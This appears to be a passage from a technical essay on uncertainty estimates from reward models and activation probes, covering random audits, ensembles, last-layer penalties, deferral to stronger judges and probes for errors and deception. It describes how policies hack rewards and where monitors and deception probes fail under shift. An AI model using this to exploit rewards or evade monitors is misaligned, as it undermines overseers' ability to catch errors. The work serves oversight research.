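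Comparing two error predictors can help locate the fault. If a predictor given only φ(x) beats the classifier's own estimate, the features contain information that the last layer isn't using properly. If it doesn't, but a predictor given the second network's features does, the first network has probably lost a distinction that the second has kept. Both predictors need labelled examples of the errors. Gollakota and colleagues tested error predictors that used the original input, and found larger gains where multicalibration was worse. The case for using a second network's features therefore rests on the theory and on earlier applications.

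Comparing two networks can reveal errors without labels. If the networks disagree on an input that has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may have missed the same thing. For example, two networks trained on captions may both miss facial expressions.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, compare a language model with a hypothetical better version of itself. Let h be the model's final hidden state, which plays the role of φ(x), and let W be the matrix that turns it into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of one). If the ideal version has hidden state h*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions satisfies

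KL(ideal ‖ actual) ≤ 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

Replacing h with h* changes each token's score by at most ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖. The normalising term in the softmax also changes by at most that amount, which gives the factor of 2.

Frozen-feature methods leave out the distance between the features a model has and the ones it ought to have. The bound measures this distance only in part, because Bakman and colleagues' ideal version has the same weights as the actual model and differs only in having the best possible prompt. If the weights can't represent some distinction under any prompt, h* lacks it too, and the measured distance can be zero while both versions are wrong.

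Nobody can compute h*, so the researchers approximate the gap for one task, answering questions about a supplied text. They look for directions in the hidden states that reflect whether the model relies on the text, understands it and answers honestly. For honesty, they compare hidden states under the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar". They then use 256 answers marked right or wrong to choose a layer for each direction and to weight the three scores.

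On three models and three sets of questions, the combined score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.78. It performed best among the methods compared in four of the nine cases. The score is a useful error detector and needs few labels and little computation, but after these approximations it is no longer a bound. Its success shows that hidden states contain some information about errors, but provides little evidence about errors in what the weights can represent.

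### Random audits

All the checks so far depend on having the right labels or the right second view. Labelling a random sample doesn't depend on any features, so it can find errors that nobody suspected. If a certain kind of error affects a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random labels include no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, we need

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

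The approximation holds for small p because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p. The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

In the earlier pool of 10,000 medical images, the rare condition made up 2%. If the model gets all of those wrong, an audit needs to label 149 randomly chosen images for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. It needs about 3,000 labels for an error that affects one input in 1,000, and about 30,000 for an error that affects one in 10,000. By the same formula, if an audit labels 300 randomly chosen inputs and finds no errors of a particular kind, we can be 95% confident that errors of that kind affect fewer than about 1% of inputs.

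One case may be enough to start an investigation, but refitting a last layer takes more cases. An audit needs about 15.7/p labels for a 95% chance of finding at least ten, or roughly 785 labels for the rare condition. After the first case is found, searching deliberately for similar ones usually takes less effort than continuing the audit.

A second network can greatly reduce the number of labels an audit needs if its features separate the groups. The medical pool has 22 conditions, including the rare one. If the second network puts each condition in its own cluster, labelling one image per cluster finds the rare condition with 22 labels. But if the second network also merges the rare condition with the common one, one label from the merged cluster has only a 4% chance of finding it. It therefore makes sense to choose some of the images purely at random, because random choices find the rare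 condition at the same rate however bad both networks are.

Random audits can find an error only if annotators can recognise it and it occurs in the data they sample. In the original example, x₁ always equals x₂, so p is zero and someone would have to collect or construct an input such as (1, −1) to find the error.

### Cost and coverage

The table compares the checks by what they cost and which faults they can reveal.

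| Check | Main cost | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out errors | Labels from the usual distribution, plus repeats to measure noise | Missing or unusable information that causes errors there | Which inputs are affected |
| Error predictor | Held-out labels and a second model | Where errors occur, if its inputs separate the cases | Inherits blind spots from φ(x) if it has no other input |
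| Conformal prediction | Held-out labels, almost no computing | Typical size of errors overall | Groups and shifts |
| Refitted last layer | Labels from each group concerned, minutes of computing | Whether a known error comes from the readout or the scale of the features | Groups nobody has thought of |
| Earlier layers | Stored activations, and labels for a refit | Information lost late in the network | Information lost early |
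| Second network | Another network to run on every input, and labels to confirm errors | Inputs that only the first network merges | Blind spots the two share |
| Random audit | About 3/p labels | Any recognisable error in the sampled data | Rare errors and new kinds of input |

The resources needed to find an error depend heavily on what is already available. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes, once they had computed the features. Lahlou and colleagues needed about as much computing to train DEUP, with its density and variance estimates, as to train an ensemble of five networks. For rare errors, the work of labelling examples will usually matter more than the computing.

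Some faults lie outside the network. If a table of house sales has no column for location, every layer of any network given that table lacks this information. Someone has to suspect that location matters and record it.

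## Can overseers rely on uncertainty from reward models and activation probes?

Overseers of language models can read only a small share of the models' output, so they use automatic scores for the rest. Many of these scores come from a small layer trained on top of a pretrained language model's features. An uncertainty estimate can help overseers decide when to pass a case to a person, give a reward less weight in training, or distrust a monitor. But if the features omit something important, a score can be wrong while its estimated uncertainty is low, and overseers may then trust the wrong score more than they would have without the estimate.

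### How training exploits a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and researchers train a reward model to predict their choices. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear layer that outputs one number:

r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function.

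A second language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses with high rewards. Its objective also subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting version, which discourages large changes. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

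π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. If the reward model overrates some kind of response by δ, training multiplies the odds of that response by exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is 148. A format that appeared in 1% of responses would then appear in about 60%, if all the other rewards were equal. An error that hardly affects accuracy on ordinary test pairs can therefore come to dominate what the policy writes. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

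Merged features cause a slightly different problem. If a sound answer and one that only looks sound have the same φ, they get the same reward, so training can't change the ratio between them. If 1% of the starting policy's answers are sound and 10% only look sound, training may make both kinds more common, but there will still be ten bad answers for every good one. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty computed from φ doesn't change that ratio either.

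### Ensembles with shared pretraining

Early attempts to measure reward uncertainty mostly used ensembles. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random last layer, and was trained on its own resample of the human comparisons. Training adjusted all the weights, so the features could change, but every member started with the same ones.

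Gleave and Irving first used an ensemble for active learning. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained a label for the one that seemed most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for choosing it, including one based on disagreement between ensemble members, but none did significantly better than choosing at random.

To check whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained another reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in how the errors ranked. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, even though its disagreement only weakly predicted its errors. Gleave and Irving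 suspected that this was because the members shared a pretrained model, but they didn't test ensembles with different ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one into five reward models for each of three tasks. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size for a given task were almost equally accurate. The largest models for Reddit summaries, for example, averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

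The reward models differed much more on outputs chosen for high reward. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining as the one that made the choice also rated the chosen outputs more highly than models with different pretraining did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors.

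Eisenstein and colleagues then used the average score of five reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries. With the largest models, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 90% of the time when the five differed in pretraining and 87.3% of the time when they differed only in fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the summaries, so it may have shared some errors with the smaller ones. A different judge without that training detected more reward hacking in policies trained on the rewards.

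Varying the pretraining did not remove the problem, because all five members overrated some of the same things. A policy trained for helpfulness gave lists in about half its answers, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still reports such shared failures as a limit of ensembles with varied pretraining. Agreement among members is therefore some evidence about responses like those that people compared, but weak evidence about responses that training has made very different.

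Disagreement between ensemble members' rewards can also be meaningless, because adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any Bradley-Terry probability. If one member scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 6 and 5, both give the same preference probability, but the variance of each answer's reward is large. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred on zero.

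### A last-layer penalty

Keeping several large reward models in memory is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, computed the uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model instead:

U(x, y) = b√(φ(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x, y))

M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum includes both responses from every training comparison, λ is a positive constant, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. Apart from scaling, U is the last-layer standard deviation √(φᵀSφ) from Bayesian linear regression.

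The simplest way to use U is to lower each response's reward according to its own uncertainty. The main method in the paper, AdvPO, applies a penalty to the policy's responses as a group. Let g be the average features of those responses minus the average features of a set of acceptable reference responses, and let ŵ be the trained last-layer weights. AdvPO maximises

ŵᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

along with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This is the policy's average lead over the references under the least favourable weights in the confidence region. Because g is an average, differences in opposite directions partly cancel, which makes the penalty milder than one applied to each response.

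The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which judges rated a method's responses better or worse than a competitor's. The rest were ties. The judgements came from GPT-4 combined with human labelling.

| Method | Competitor | Dialogue: better / worse | Summaries: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response | No uncertainty penalty | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Penalty on each response | Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
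| AdvPO | No uncertainty penalty | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO | No uncertainty penalty, but with references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO | Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |

Both penalties improved the policy. Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries probably came from the reference responses, since its lead fell from 57 to 16 percentage points when the competitor used them too.

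Zhang and colleagues also tested whether U follows the reward model's errors. They trained a reward model with 7 billion weights on labels from one with 13 billion. As the policy learned to exploit the smaller model, that model's rewards drifted away from the larger one's and U increased. Disagreement among three 3-billion-weight models was a less reliable sign of this drift. But the 7-billion and 13-billion models both came from the LLaMA family, so the smaller one's features may have contained most of what it needed to imitate the larger. Human preferences could depend on information that is missing from both models' features.

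The theory behind the method bounds the gap between the true and estimated reward by U plus a constant, which has to cover whatever part of the true reward these features can't express. Zhang and colleagues ignore the constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. But the actual error it covers could be close to zero for one response and close to the full constant for another, and U doesn't distinguish them.

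They justify relying on the features by citing the breadth of language-model pretraining and experiments such as Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer refits. But those refits used labels balanced across the relevant groups and left many errors on text tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues object that this kind of penalty covers uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons but not uncertainty "in the representations made available through pretraining". The formula supports their objection, because if the policy's responses have the same average features as the references, g is zero and so is the penalty, however bad the responses are.

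The experiments are good evidence that the penalty helps keep training near responses that the reward model can rank. They don't show that a reward with a small U is correct.

### How large should the discount be?

Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for discounting an uncertain reward. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of the reward with a worse one, at a cost of β times the divergence between the two. The resulting reward is

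−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², this equals μ − s²/(2β). For an ensemble, the general formula gives the average reward when β is very large and the lowest reward from any member as β approaches zero. Several rules that researchers had used separately are therefore special cases of this formula.

With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the reward by 1.25, which could easily change what the policy learns. A standard deviation of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.0005. In the running example, the last-layer standard deviation was 0.01 at an input where the prediction was wrong by 2. Similarly, if every member of an ensemble gives a bad response a reward of 3, the formula gives 3 for any β. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the discount is only as informative as the distribution it starts from. They also note that a variance estimate from five members has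 a typical relative error of 71%.

Overseers can allow for feature errors directly, but only crudely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers how much error it would take to reverse the sign of a response's advantage A, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. The last-layer weights w would have to move by at least |A|/‖φ − φ̄‖, where φ is the response's feature vector and φ̄ is the average feature vector. Alternatively, the features would have to move by at least |A|/‖w‖. If A is 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 2, a feature error of 0.25 in the worst direction is enough. Smaller advantages tolerate less feature error, but two responses with the same advantage get the same tolerance, even if φ represents one correctly and the other badly.

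### Recent tests of reward uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating reward uncertainty. Two freeze the language model and put either a Bayesian linear layer or an ensemble of small networks on its features. Another trains an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the network. The fourth fine-tunes the model and applies MC dropout to its final features. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

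The frozen-feature methods did worse than the other two when they started from a general-purpose language model. They did much better when they started from one already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference comparisons. The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings, so freezing features that suit the task isn't necessarily a disadvantage. An earlier comparison cited in *UMM-RM* (2025) found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than several linear layers on one shared network. *RewardUQ* doesn't test this, because its experiments don't train a policy against the rewards.

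Its Bayesian layer also differs from Zhang and colleagues' method by building the covariance from the difference between the two responses' features, whereas M uses each response's features separately. This could matter because a comparison provides no information about the weight of a feature that is the same in both responses. For example, if every response in 100 training pairs has a formality feature of 1, uncorrelated with the other features, M grows by 200 in that direction, even though the labels contain no evidence about whether people like formality. With λ = b = 1, a new response with a formality of 3 then gets an uncertainty of only 0.21 from that feature, compared with 3 when using feature differences. M can therefore hide even a readout error that the method could have flagged using the same features.

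Some evidence suggests that feature distance can detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model with an information bottleneck, which encourages its features to keep only what helps predict preferences. In those features, reward-hacked responses were outliers, as measured by their Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses. This supports using distance to flag hacks like those in the experiments. But a hack could still have ordinary features if it depends on something that didn't help predict preferences in the training data, and a bottleneck makes that more likely. Keeping a policy close to familiar responses doesn't guarantee that it will avoid reward hacking either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies kept closer to a reference in earlier training hacked the reward more during later online training.

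In the most encouraging recent result, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward once, on answers from four other language models, and kept it fixed while training a policy with 1.7 billion weights. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the average reward never exceeded the share of answers that were correct, and the gap between the two stayed flat. A fixed reward can therefore stay trustworthy as a policy changes, at least for one small model. But the researchers checked this with an answer key that neither the reward nor the policy had access to. Without one, overseers would need to label a sample of the policy's own outputs to make the same check.

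In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) studied models that estimate, partway through a mathematical solution, the chance that it will end in the right answer. These models often overestimate that chance. Adjusting the estimates using the models' hidden states substantially improved calibration for models that already ranked solutions reliably. This recalibration can correct inflated probabilities, but it can't separate good solutions from bad ones that have the same hidden state and the same original estimate.

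### Deferring to a better judge

Overseers can also send uncertain cases to a more reliable person or model instead of lowering the reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), using a reward model that compares two responses and estimates its uncertainty with SNGP, the distance-aware method described earlier. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they passed the pair to a stronger but slower language model.

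On two benchmarks, the comparison model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. Its average uncertainty was also higher on the benchmarks than on data like its training set. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and policies trained on the resulting rewards also performed better. This is good evidence for using feature-based uncertainty to decide which cases should get a more resource-intensive check.

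Overseers can use a reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to check, but it doesn't show how many errors remain among the rest. For example, a reward model might get 200 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, with 150 of the mistakes among the 300 most uncertain. Sending those 300 to a perfect judge would leave 50 mistakes, while sending a random 300 would leave about 140. But those 50 are all in comparisons that nobody will check, and optimising against the reward model tends to make exploitable mistakes more common.

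Xu and colleagues report that a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, on the hard part of a benchmark that tests resistance to misleading style. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, was right 78.9% of the time. But a reward model can defer to such a judge only on pairs it is uncertain about. Pairs it gets confidently wrong because its features emphasise style never reach the better judge, which could leave many errors uncorrected.

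Last-layer uncertainty can also determine what people label. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies last-layer Laplace to about 512 weights on a frozen language model and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose comparisons for people to judge. This could pass over a bad kind of response, just as active learning passed over the rare condition in the medical images.

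### Probes for wrong answers

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. The activations serve as the features φ(x), and the probe is a new last layer that predicts something an overseer wants to know, such as whether the model's answer is wrong. Like other frozen-feature methods, it adds very little computation.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to test how well they work on unfamiliar data. Their main tests used two language models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, and six datasets, three requiring short answers to questions and three requiring long answers or summaries. The training data became progressively less like the test set over five settings, but each probe had the same amount of it.

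Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as one discards the most uncertain answers first. A score of 1 matches discarding the worst answers first, 0 matches discarding answers at random, and a negative score is worse than random. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets in each group. "Answer probability" is the probability the language model assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe.

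| Answers | Method | Same dataset | Mixed tasks, test dataset left out | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short | Final-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short | Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short | Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
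| Long | Middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | Final-layer probe | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Long | Answer probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Long | Hybrid Back-Off | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Tests on familiar short answers showed little difference between the middle-layer and final-layer probes, and both were useful. But the final-layer probe did worse than random in two of the four shifted settings. The middle-layer probe remained somewhat useful, though it did worse than the plain answer probability as soon as the data changed. Averaging activations over the whole answer worked better under shift than using only the last token. The probe's architecture mattered less than the choice of layer and tokens.

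The size of the decline depends partly on how one measures correctness. The scores in the table use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged correctness instead, the middle-layer probe kept 46% to 81% of its original score on shifted short answers, compared with 41% to 73% under AlignScore.

Probes that Stacey and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset could still do well, even on datasets where transferred probes failed, so the activations still contained information about correctness. The relationship between activations and correctness had changed from one dataset to another, so most of these failures look like readout errors. Overseers could correct them with labels from the new setting, but they would first have to notice that the old probe no longer worked.

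Hybrid Back-Off is designed to detect this automatically. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's activations and the probe's training data, and relies more on the answer probability as the distance grows. On short answers, its scores under the largest shifts matched those of the answer probability, so the distance had correctly identified whole datasets as unfamiliar. On long answers, detecting the shift didn't help, because the answer probability was no better than random. Overseers may have to fall back on a person in such cases.

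Detection might also be harder in practice than in these tests. All the answers in a shifted test come from a different dataset, so the method doesn't have to find a few unfamiliar cases among thousands of ordinary ones. The method ranks all the test answers together, whereas a live monitor has to judge each answer as it arrives.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, reached similar conclusions by varying one design choice at a time. They trained probes on 19 kinds of features from language models with 4 to 12 billion weights, using seven datasets of short questions. Simple linear probes on raw activations or attention patterns were hard to beat on familiar data, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful results. The linear probes' advantage narrowed considerably on unfamiliar data. More compressed features, such as measures of how widely the activations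 spread, lost less performance there, perhaps because they contain less dataset-specific detail.

They then took the probes trained on the short questions and tested them on separate factual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The best probes needed only one answer and were competitive with methods that generate five answers and compare them. But no type of method was best for every language model and subject. Several combinations of features and subjects performed close to chance, and some false claims still received high confidence.

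The two studies disagree about which probes transfer best. Srey and colleagues found that larger, nonlinear probes usually did worse under distribution shift, while Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on the training method. Both studies support using probes to rank answers like those in the training data, but neither gives overseers a way to choose a probe they can trust in a new setting without labels from that setting.

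A probe that ranks errors well can still have an unreliable threshold. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the activations of a separate language model to detect statements that a supplied text doesn't support. Its AUROC was 0.894 over all the data and 0.859 averaged over separate tasks. F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught, was 0.763 at a fixed threshold. It fell to about 0.40 for the two language models that made unsupported statements in about 10% of responses.

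Much of a drop like this can occur even if the features don't change. If a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of good responses, its F1 is 0.76 when 40% of responses contain an error and 0.44 when 10% do. In the second case, fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Overseers who move a threshold from one model to another therefore need to recheck it, even if the detector ranks responses as well as before.

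### Probes for deception

Safety monitors often look for things, such as deception, that are harder to label than factual mistakes. To train a probe for deception, researchers typically collect a model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to deceive. The probe may then learn to recognise the instructions instead of the deception, much as a bird classifier may learn to recognise water in the background instead of the bird.

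*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five deception probes. Three had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best probe reached only 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on one of the new datasets, where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions. On the other, where the deception was in the answer itself, the best score was 0.706.

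The probes scored perfectly on the familiar data and 0.95 on a new dataset, but still detected a different kind of deception poorly. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on a model with 70 billion weights scored 0.964 on the dataset where these probes reached only 0.706. Results from small models may underestimate what probes on current models can do, but the probes also differed, so this one comparison can't establish that size was the cause.

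Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single general-purpose probe improved the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that overseers could get the larger gain if they knew the type of deception in advance. A low score from a probe for one type of deception is therefore weak evidence that other types are absent.

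Activations can still contain information about truth when a probe transfers poorly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses experiments in which changing only the writing style reduced probes on a 27-billion-weight model to chance. Training on more varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. The paper also cites work that describes a change of context as rotating and rescaling the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

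Such a rotation can leave uncertainty low. Suppose the activations of true and false statements form Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 3 apart. The best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.98. If a new context rotates the line between the centres by 80 degrees, the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.64, although a new probe would again reach 0.98. Each new centre is only 1.5 standard deviations from the overall mean, in a direction that the training data covered well, so a last-layer posterior fitted to plenty of old data would have little uncertainty there. Frozen-feature uncertainty would largely miss this readout error because it is calculated as if the old relationship between features and labels still held.

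### A useful filter

Overseers have good reason to use these signals when choosing what to review. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but a signal only somewhat better than random selection still makes that time more productive. Last-layer uncertainty takes little compute, and using it has improved policies and helped select which comparisons to send to a better judge. Feature distance has been used to identify entire datasets as unfamiliar.

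For instance, suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 outputs are harmful, of which 140 have unusual features and 60 have features like those of ordinary outputs. Reviewers have time to read 500. If the 500 most uncertain outputs include 126 of the 140, reviewers who read those will find far more harmful outputs than the 10 or so they would find by choosing at random. Filtering by uncertainty is therefore worth doing even though it misses the other 60.

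Approving outputs as safe because their uncertainty is low requires the much stronger assumption that harmful outputs rarely have familiar features. The evidence from ensembles, probes and reward models does not support this assumption in general. If a penalty discourages only the errors that uncertainty can detect, the policy may even end up exploiting the errors it misses.

If overseers have time to check only a few outputs and a missed error does little harm, it is sensible to let the least uncertain ones through. But overseers can't tell from low uncertainty how many errors they are letting through, and it isn't a good enough reason to skip other checks where a single error could be catastrophic.

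The distinction becomes more important if developers use the alarms to retrain the model. In the example, retraining might reduce the harmful outputs with unusual features from 140 to 10, while those with ordinary features increase from 60 to 190. The model would appear safer because the filter would raise fewer correct alarms, but it would still produce 200 harmful outputs. If reviewers had used 100 of their 500 readings to check randomly chosen outputs, they would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the 190 harmful outputs with ordinary features.
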